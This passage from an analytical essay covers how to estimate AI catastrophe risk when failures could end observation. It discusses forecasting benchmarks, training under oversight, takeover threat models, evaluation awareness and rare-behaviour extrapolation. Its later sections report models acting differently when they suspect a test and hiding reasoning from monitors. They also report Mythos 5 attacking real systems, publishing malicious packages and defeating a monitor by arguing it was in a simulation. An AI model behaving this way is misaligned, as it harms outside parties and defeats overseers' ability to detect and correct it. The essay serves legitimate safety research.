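An overall estimate of 1% would be a contradiction, whether or not anyone could trade on it.

The models in the study often gave inconsistent forecasts. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke this rule in 58% of the pairs based on questions from forecasting websites. A pair counted as a violation if it was at least as inconsistent as answers of 50% and 60%.

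Some checks also helped to identify the more accurate models. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score, where a higher score means worse forecasts, at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. But violations of the rule about opposites correlated at 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so they were not a dependable guide. The study covered few models, and part of the correlation arose because stronger models tended to be better at both consistency and forecasting.

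Consistency rules constrain how forecasts relate to each other, but they barely limit the overall level of risk a person can forecast. In the thousand-world example, someone could forecast zero risk every year, or 50% every year while combining the years correctly, and never break a rule. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other rules or improve its real forecasts. Conversely, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that training a model to forecast also made its long-term predictions more consistent. Consistency may therefore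 be more useful as a sign of good forecasting than as a target for training. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so researchers can compare consistency now with accuracy later.

### Replaying a simulated world

In a simulation, an evaluator outside the world can see how often it ends, which the inhabitants of the thousand worlds cannot. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) runs a simulated world up to a certain point, gives a language model a written report on the world's state and history, and asks it to forecast what will happen next. The researchers then restart the world from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers and treat the share of runs in which an event occurs as the event's true probability. For example, if a nuclear meltdown occurs in 15 of the 1,000 runs, its probability is 1.5%.

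They can therefore compare a forecast, f, with the true probability, q, instead of with a single outcome. For rare events, the penalty is

q × log₂(q ÷ f) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − f))

For an event with a true probability of 1.5%, this gives:

| Forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.039 |
| 1.5% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.42 |

A forecast of zero, which earns a perfect score whenever the evaluator has to survive the event, is the worst possible answer here.

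To study rare events, Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They let 15 cities run without a mayor, paused each one after 20 and 30 game years, and asked 24 models to forecast disasters and other changes over the next three to ten years. For 940 questions, the true probability was above zero but no higher than 5%, with an average of 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated these probabilities. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and none did as well as a constant forecast of 5%. More capable models tended to overestimate by less.

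Part of this result comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose two equally common kinds of city produce the same report, but the chance of a disaster is 1% in one kind and 15% in the other. The best possible forecast from the report is 8% for both. The rare-event set would include only the question about the safer city, so even a perfect forecaster would seem to overestimate its risk by a factor of eight. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their models have less information than the simulator, but this is unlikely to explain the whole error, since eight of the 24 models did no better than the average rate of similar events in the other cities.

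The models made the same mistake in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five civilizations compete. They gave rare events average probabilities of 13% to 34%, when the true average was 2%. The nine models that beat the simple average gave the lowest forecasts overall, which made them less accurate on ordinary questions. A model can therefore score well on rare events by giving low forecasts in general.

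The FreeCiv results also contain a small selection effect. The researchers discarded two of 8,000 runs because the civilization through which they observed the game had died before the end, and they replaced one whole game because this had happened in 3.1% of its runs. Even evaluators outside a world therefore have to make sure that their means of observing it survives. Lee and colleagues disclose the discarded runs and the replaced game, and calculate that replacing a single run could change an event's overall frequency by at most 0.1 percentage points.

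### From a simulation to the real world

Models that forecast well in these simulations also tend to do well on some other forecasting tests. Their ranking correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on Metaculus's test of AI forecasters and at 0.86 with a leaderboard based on prediction markets, but at only 0.37 with ForecastBench, an older benchmark of real-world questions. Much of the agreement may reflect general ability. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for the models' overall capability, they could not rule out that the remaining correlations were zero.

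They also found that the models' high-end forecasts were too low in both settings. In FreeCiv, they asked models for a number that the true value had only a 25% chance of exceeding. When models forecast 150 turns ahead, the true value exceeded that number 56% of the time. When models used data on measles in American states from 1928 to 1962 to forecast cases 20 weeks ahead, the real number exceeded the equivalent forecast 82% of the time.

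The measles result makes the simulations more credible as a way to find flaws, but the error it found differs from the one in Micropolis. The models gave too much probability to specific rare events in Micropolis and too little to extremely high values in the measles forecasts. Lowering the probability of every disaster in response to the Micropolis result could therefore make a model's forecasts of large epidemics worse. Nobody has yet tested whether training in simulated worlds improves forecasts of the real one.

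Extinction forecasts are also harder to test by simulation. The chance of a meltdown in Micropolis follows from rules that its programmers wrote. Researchers could write a simulation in which AI sometimes destroys humanity, but the frequency would depend on their own assumptions about AI. They could use the simulation to test whether a forecaster reasons well from those assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are right.

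### Early indicators

The remaining approach is to forecast real events that should happen before a catastrophe and would make it more or less likely. Evaluators can then score the forecasts with an ordinary proper scoring rule before any catastrophe occurs. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) observe that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They suggest rewarding forecasters for predicting which short-run questions other forecasters will find most informative, though that again rewards agreement.

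Suppose a worried forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks that some warning event has a 60% chance of happening before 2030 if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it is not. Her forecast for the warning event is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

Suppose a worried forecaster and a relaxed forecaster both give a warning event a 24% chance. They receive the same score whether or not it happens. The relaxed forecaster gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and thinks the warning is equally likely whether or not catastrophe follows. If the warning occurs, the relaxed forecaster's estimate of catastrophe therefore stays at 0.1%, while the worried forecaster's rises to 25%. The score tests their forecast of the warning but not their beliefs about its link to catastrophe. Testing that link directly would require a set of comparable histories, including some that ended in catastrophe.

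The persuasion tournament has several indicators of this kind. The experts gave the Mathematical Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. One question, which resolves in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favor the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups expected it.

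Even a "yes" would mainly be evidence about how fast AI is advancing. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that general AI would arrive by 2070. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the median expert put it at 6%. Faster progress should therefore raise both groups' estimates, but it would not show which group is right about the danger such AI poses.

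The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their views were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The skeptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Some of the dispute may therefore be about how soon serious harm will come and whether it will kill everyone. Indicators of the speed of AI progress could help with the timing, but they would provide little evidence about whether anyone would survive.

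An indicator must also appear before the catastrophe, or nobody will score the forecast of that indicator. If the danger can suppress the indicator, as the boiler fault did when it cut the alarm's wire, its absence is not evidence of safety.

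## Training AI systems on feedback from a working overseer

Developers often train an AI system by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behavior more common. The overseer that assigns the scores may be a person, another AI model, or an automatic check. An attempt that disables the overseer gets no score, so developers adjust the system using only the attempts that left the overseer working.

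### The value of a lost episode

Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies, or ways of acting. Policy A earns a reward of 1 in every episode and never ends oversight. Policy B earns 1.2 in nine episodes out of ten, but the tenth ends oversight and produces no score. After 1,000 episodes of each, the developer has 1,000 scores of 1 for A and about 900 scores of 1.2 for B. The comparison depends on how the developer treats the roughly 100 missing scores.

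| Treatment of lost episodes | Average for A | Average for B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1 | 1.2 | B |
| Count each as 0 | 1 | 1.08 | B |
| Count each as −10 | 1 | 0.08 | A |

The policies tie when a lost episode is worth −0.8, because 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1. Nobody can tell from the 1,900 recorded scores whether the true value is above or below −0.8, so the designer has to judge how bad losing oversight would be and put a number on it. Counting lost episodes as zero is also a judgment, though a designer can make it by accident. In AIXI, for example, death is worth zero by default.

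If B ended oversight in only one episode in a million, A would be better only if a lost episode were worth less than about −200,000. The choice between the policies would then depend on whether losing control of a system is 10,000 or 10 million times as bad as an ordinary episode is good, and few designers could say which with confidence.

The developer also has to be able to apply the penalty. If each episode runs on its own sealed-off computer, the developer can count the 100 that never reported back, much as Wald counted missing bombers, and score each one −10. But if an episode ends the developer's oversight, nobody can record the −10. Oversight has about a 12% chance of surviving 20 episodes of policy B, and if it did, the developer would see 20 scores of 1.2 and no missing episodes.

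The penalty can then affect training only as a prediction. The developer estimates the chance that a policy will end oversight, multiplies it by the penalty and subtracts the result, here 0.1 × 10 = 1, from the expected reward of 1.08. Both the chance and the size of the penalty have to come from outside the record, for example from a mentor like the one Plaut and his coauthors assume.

### Errors that retraining can fix

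AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Low stakes alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano separates out the part of this problem that ordinary feedback could solve. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This definition excludes situations where an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

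Within these limits, developers don't have to foresee every difficult case. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the losses become large.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and k the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions. Over T decisions, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned system should grow no faster than

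ρ × k × √T

If ρ is 1 and k is 10, this is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions and 10,000 over a million, ignoring a constant factor, so the average shortfall per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

Christiano measures the loss from each decision by how much worse off it would leave people if the system behaved well from then on. These losses add up to the total shortfall, so training that reduces them one at a time also reduces the total. For models with a simple mathematical form, theorists have proved an upper limit on this total that grows with √T, where T is the number of decisions. Christiano acknowledges that no such proof covers neural networks, but he expects them to behave similarly.

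If a single decision could destroy the value of a million decisions worth 1 each, then ρ is a million. Even with k at 1, the formula gives a billion, which is 1,000 times everything at stake, so the guarantee is useless. High-stakes decisions like this one make up the rest of the alignment problem. Christiano calls this part "handling catastrophes" and finds it harder to define.

Policy B is low-stakes if "ending oversight" means that a monitoring program crashes and restarts a minute later, and high-stakes if nobody can ever turn the monitoring back on.

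Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still cause great harm there if people approved each step without understanding it. A later reviewer of the post thought that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, and that scenarios of AI catastrophe had come to rely more on deceptive systems acting abruptly and irreversibly. Overseers can't correct mistakes of that kind by learning from their outcomes.

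### The first critical try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI is a high-stakes problem in this sense. An online supplement to the book explains their reasoning, which a participant reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change their goals in the Before period, but would succeed in the After period if they tried. Developers can test and correct systems only in the Before period, but the alignment has to hold in the After period. It has to work on the first critical try because "failure kills the observer," as one contributor to the discussion wrote.

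The supplement compares this to trying out a coworker, Bob, as the mock dictator of a town before making him the dictator of a country. During the trial Bob has no army and the townspeople can still refuse him the job, so his good behavior is poor evidence of what he would do with real power.

The argument allows that earlier experience can be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with strong theories of how a space probe will work sometimes get it right the first time. They think AI researchers lack such theories, and that an AI's mind may change greatly as it becomes superintelligent or creates successors.

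Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) makes the idea of a first critical try more precise by tying it to the first time, if any, that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes several versions, including one in which a single system could do this without help from others, and considers whether people could prevent each version without giving up superhuman AI altogether.

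A later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends the argument with examples from engineering and war. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, since nobody could go to Mars to repair it. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction.

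The essay also answers the objection that developers will get many tries because AI systems will make many separate decisions. France could have survived losing many clashes with German soldiers in 1940, but it could not rebuild its defenses and fight the invasion again.

These examples show that a single error can destroy the means of correcting errors, but not how likely that is for AI. Viking 1 had also worked for six years before the error, on a planet where nobody could have tested it in advance.

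### What the replies need to be true

Many critics accept the gap between Before and After but doubt that it makes disaster nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects the probability of more than 98% that it attributes to Yudkowsky. A review in Lawfare argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

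Gradual deployment is one answer to the last of these. In the LessWrong discussion, an alignment researcher expects a long series of models, each with slightly more capability and responsibility than the last. Bob would work as an intern, then as a manager, then perhaps as the real mayor of a town. The researcher argues that if such models tended to pursue hidden aims, they would cause visible and growing failures well before any could kill everyone. It would be strange for every model to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks.

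This reply works only if dangerous tendencies appear in models too weak to take over. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's methods produce models with harmful hidden aims, and that each generation of such models would have a 30% chance of revealing them. Five generations without an incident would then lower the 20% to about 4%. But if the models had no reason to act until they could take over, the same five generations would leave it at 20%, just as the plant manager could learn nothing from the silent alarm once the fault had cut its wire.

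Another participant, who thinks the gap between the two periods is important, suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might still make an early attempt if it expected more powerful AIs to come later. People would also have to respond well to such warnings, and the alignment researcher concedes that they might explain the failures away. A commenter on another essay, *The Problem*, estimated that three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

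Other critics emphasize what researchers can learn from smaller failures. *Irretrievability* quotes several of them, including Christiano, who expects to learn a lot about alignment from ordinary trial and error, and Sam Marks, who points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that lessons from current models should apply to more powerful ones and, by the same reasoning, that safety methods which show no sign of working now probably won't work later.

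This training can succeed only if large failures have the same causes as small ones and the remedies keep working as models grow. One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A skeptic replied that AI techniques often look good at small scale, or under light optimization, and then break down. The alignment researcher agreed that results can get worse with scale but expected developers to notice. Developers could notice a problem that worsens steadily, but until some system had a real chance of taking over, they could not measure how a system responds to one.

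Anthropic has described a procedure based on this kind of learning, in which developers would audit a system repeatedly during training, using many methods in parallel. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, undo as much of the training as necessary and try again. At least one audit has to catch each serious problem. Five audits that each have an independent 50% chance of missing a problem will all miss it about 3% of the time, but if they share the same blind spot, they will all miss it half the time.

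Simulated catastrophes could supply the missing scores more directly. If an AI system ended oversight inside a simulated world, the real overseer could still record the episode and score it −10. The result would be useful only if the system behaved in the simulation as it would in reality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that researchers could try to build convincing simulations, guided by a theory of how the AI thinks, but they object that nobody could fully check the theory until an AI had a real opportunity to take over.

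### Tests that a model may recognize

Every evaluation has an evaluator present, so its results apply elsewhere only if the model behaves the same way without one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, examines this problem when it tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties are weakening faster than AISI expected.

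If suspecting a test changed the model's behavior, good test results would be much weaker evidence of safety. The 96% figure does not show that this happened, or that the model was sure it was in a test. Suppose a harmful model faces 100 scenarios and misbehaves in 10% of those it believes are real. If it believes they are all real, it has about one chance in 38,000 of passing every one. If it suspects a test in 96 of them and behaves well in those, it has a 66% chance of passing all 100, because only the other four can expose it. A perfect result would then multiply the odds that the model is safe by only 1.5, even if a safe model always passed.

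A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes recognizing a test from acting differently because of it. A model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested could recognize every test without making the results less reliable. Anthropic linked signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

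Some evidence suggests that observation can change what models do. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew a program was monitoring them.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in an AISI evaluation. In simulations of the situation, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

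Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Developers may have trained the newer models better, or the models may have been more aware that they were being tested.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. For tests of this kind, AISI built a simulated workplace based on Petri, an open-source testing tool. Models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test in this workplace than in Petri itself. AISI also used the simulation to run tasks based on its own staff's use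 of a coding assistant, which helps show whether the task or the artificial surroundings make models suspicious.

AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. AISI advises caution about all of these results, because models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehavior.

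Developers rely on evidence from earlier models and tests when they assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, partly because of experience with earlier models. It treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes and that a model's dangerous tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Either would weaken the case for relying on earlier models and tests.

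### From a thousand queries to a billion

A test can also miss a behavior because the behavior is rare. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.3% of queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 5% chance of finding none. A billion user queries would produce about three million harmful answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to learn more from a test in which nothing went wrong. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same query can lead to different answers. Each query therefore has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the answer will show the unwanted behavior. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer. A query that led to a refusal in the test might still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000.

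Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top of the distribution will often follow a simple pattern:

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a + b × ln n

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

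For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries (n) | Size of the exponent | Level that one query in n reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
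| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The most dangerous query in a million would produce the behavior about one time in 18, compared with about one time in 1,000 for the most dangerous query in a test of 1,000 queries.

Small probabilities also accumulate. If each query has elicitation probability pᵢ and receives one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

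1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million probability produce at least one harmful answer 63% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

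The new method's average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, instead of concentrating on the highest ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

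The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, many roles, such as business or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no role in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in more open-ended situations.

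The largest deployments in the study were only about 1,000 times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but did not check this, because that would have taken millions or billions of queries. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, but real users may change their requests in response to the model or find new uses for it.

Test awareness would break the same assumption. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the method predicts how it would behave in a much larger test rather than when it could really take over. The method would also fail if a model never tended to misbehave until it had a real chance of taking over, because the test would provide no small probabilities of misbehavior to extrapolate from.

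Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also use the method after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use and forecasting how much longer the model can operate at low risk. The data would then come from the same situations the forecast is about. But if the behavior could end oversight, developers would have to act on the forecast before they could find out whether it was right.

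## Estimating AI risk from close calls and a clean record

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, no AI system has destroyed or overpowered humanity. Under the cancellation result, people who doubt that AI is dangerous can cite those years as evidence, even though a catastrophe would have left nobody to count them. It is harder to work out how much evidence such a short record provides.

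### What zero catastrophes show

If the chance of catastrophe is p every year, the chance of n clean years is

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians often reject any value of p that would have made the observed record less than 5% likely. After four clean years, this rule excludes only values above about 53%. A yearly risk of 50% is not excluded, because a world facing that risk would have a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of surviving four years.

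For longer records the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean years (n) | Highest constant yearly risk not excluded | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Someone who started by treating every value of p as equally likely would estimate the risk for year five at one in six, and someone with good reasons to expect a low risk would estimate it to be much lower.

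Software engineers ran into the same limit decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what testing can show about programs whose failure could crash an airliner. The usual target for such programs was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to support that claim. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who knows almost nothing about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000. They concluded that testing alone could not show that a program is as reliable as airliners need it to be.

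Testers can run 1,000 copies of a program at once, which would cut the 340,000 years to 340, but humanity has only one history to observe. Counting in smaller units, such as chatbot conversations, doesn't help either. After a billion harmless conversations, the risk per conversation could still be as high as about three in a billion, and at that rate the next billion conversations would have a 95% chance of including a catastrophe.

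### When the risk is rising

These limits assume that the risk stays the same, which is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months. If the risk starts at one unit and doubles every year, the first four years carry 15 units in total (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), and the fifth carries 16.

Let s be the chance of surviving one unit. The chance of four clean years is then s^15, which falls to 5% when s is about 0.82. At that value, the chance of surviving year five is s^16, or about 4%, so the record rules out only a year-five risk above 96%. The table gives this upper limit for other trends.

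| How the risk changes each year | Highest year-five risk not excluded |
|---|---|
| Halves | 9.5% |
| Stays constant | 53% |
| Grows by 20% | 69% |
| Doubles | 96% |

If the risk doubles every year, the upper limit on the coming year's risk never falls below 95%, even after a century of waiting, because each new year carries one unit more risk than all earlier years combined.

A clean record is possible under every row, so we can't use it to tell which row is right. For that we need to know how fast the systems are improving and whether safety methods are keeping up. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that nobody knows whether to measure exposure to AI risk in years, computing power or training data. Four years in which developers used steadily more computing power is a short record, and it is even shorter if the danger depends mainly on the largest systems,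 which have existed for only a few months.

### Surviving a close call

A record without catastrophes may still contain close calls. Let P again be the chance per period of a potentially fatal event, and Q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history with k events in n periods, all of them survived, is

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

When a geologist knows Q in advance, the last factor cancels. With AI, nobody knows P or Q. But P appears only in the first two factors and Q only in the last, so someone whose initial beliefs about the two are independent can revise them separately, using the number of events as evidence of how often they happen and the survivals as evidence of how deadly they are.

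Ten survived close calls favor Q = 0.9 over Q = 0.5 by

(0.9 ÷ 0.5)^10 ≈ 357

to one. If every value of Q was equally likely at first, the chance that the next event is fatal falls from 1/2 to 1/12.

The risk for the next period is the chance of an event multiplied by the chance that the event is fatal. The table applies this calculation to 110 periods, assuming at first that all values of P and Q are equally likely.

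| Close calls on record | Chance of an event next period | Chance that it would be fatal | Risk for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 50% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 33% | 0.60% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 8.3% | 0.82% |
| 50 | 46% | 1.9% | 0.88% |

The values in the last column hardly change because every close call makes such events look more common but less deadly. With these starting beliefs, no number of close calls can double the estimate.

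Close calls raise the estimate much more for someone who already knows how deadly they are. If Q is known to be 0.9, the estimate rises from 0.09% with no close calls to 0.98% with ten, an elevenfold increase. The frequency and deadliness of close calls are not independent if they have a common cause. For example, if a careless laboratory has both more accidents and worse ones, frequent close calls are also a reason to expect deadlier accidents.

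### Luck and resilience

The figure of 357 to one depends on ten comparable trials, but real close calls differ. On November 9, 1979, American air defense computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood down. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm before ground radar could confirm this. The first outcome owed a lot to a backup that worked as designed, and the second to one man's judgment. Neither alarm was certain to lead to war, and a war might not have killed everyone, so surviving them is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

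It helps to ask how far each event got. Imagine that an accident must pass three safeguards before it becomes a catastrophe, and that nobody knows at first how good any of them is. If the first safeguard stopped all ten accidents so far, the other two have never had a test. The estimated chance that the next accident gets past all three is

1/12 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 2%

If all ten got past the first two safeguards and only the third stopped them, the estimate is

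11/12 × 11/12 × 1/12 ≈ 7%

Both histories contain ten accidents and no catastrophe, but the second is more than three times as worrying.

AI researchers can come close to rerunning an incident under changed conditions, whereas nobody can rerun the 1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm with a different officer on duty. In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because someone had configured the exercises wrongly.

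In one incident, an internal research model broke into outside accounts, realized they were real and stopped. The outcome of this close call was reassuring, but it may have been luck. When the researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the same episode, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

In another episode, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When the researchers edited the episode to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

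The study also found that the filters Anthropic uses on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents examined in depth, and that the filters in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A program that checks models' written reasoning afterward would have missed the PyPI attack, because the program also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Safeguards provide less protection than their number suggests when the same bad argument can defeat them, as do audits that share a blind spot.

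None of the four incidents came close to ending humanity. Each involved a single copy of a model trying to finish its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other copies. The incidents are therefore some evidence of how often models act recklessly, but almost none about Q, the chance of surviving an AI system that set out to take control. Counting them as survived close calls would make humanity look more resilient than the evidence supports.

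### Failures that nobody noticed

So far we have assumed that every failure appears in the record. That is safe for a failure that would kill everyone, since anyone alive knows it hasn't happened. But a failure that leaves people alive and unaware could be missing from the record, such as a model that copies itself to an outside server and does nothing further for a year.

If people notice a share d of failures and the rest leave the record running, the chance of a clean year is

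1 − d × (yearly risk)

The historian in the thousand-world example compared yearly risks of 1% and 20% after ten clean years. The table repeats the comparison for failures that people can miss.

| Share of failures noticed | Odds favoring 1% over 20% | Chance that the risk is 1%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4 : 1 | 89% |
| Half | 2.7 : 1 | 73% |
| A tenth | 1.2 : 1 | 55% |
| None | 1 : 1 | 50% |

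If people notice only a tenth of failures, ten clean years are worth very little.

The incidents of 2026 show how low that share can be before anyone searches. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents. Anthropic's record had seemed clean mainly because nobody had checked for this kind of failure.

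The first search also missed a set of test runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and this turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

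Finding all four known incidents again is only a small test of the scan. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. By the same arithmetic as for four clean years, the result rules out only miss rates above 53%. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain hidden.

The rate of failure also depends heavily on which runs people count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, with its usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of them, about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. The two figures cover different models and conditions, so neither is a general rate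 of misbehavior.

### Seventy-two days

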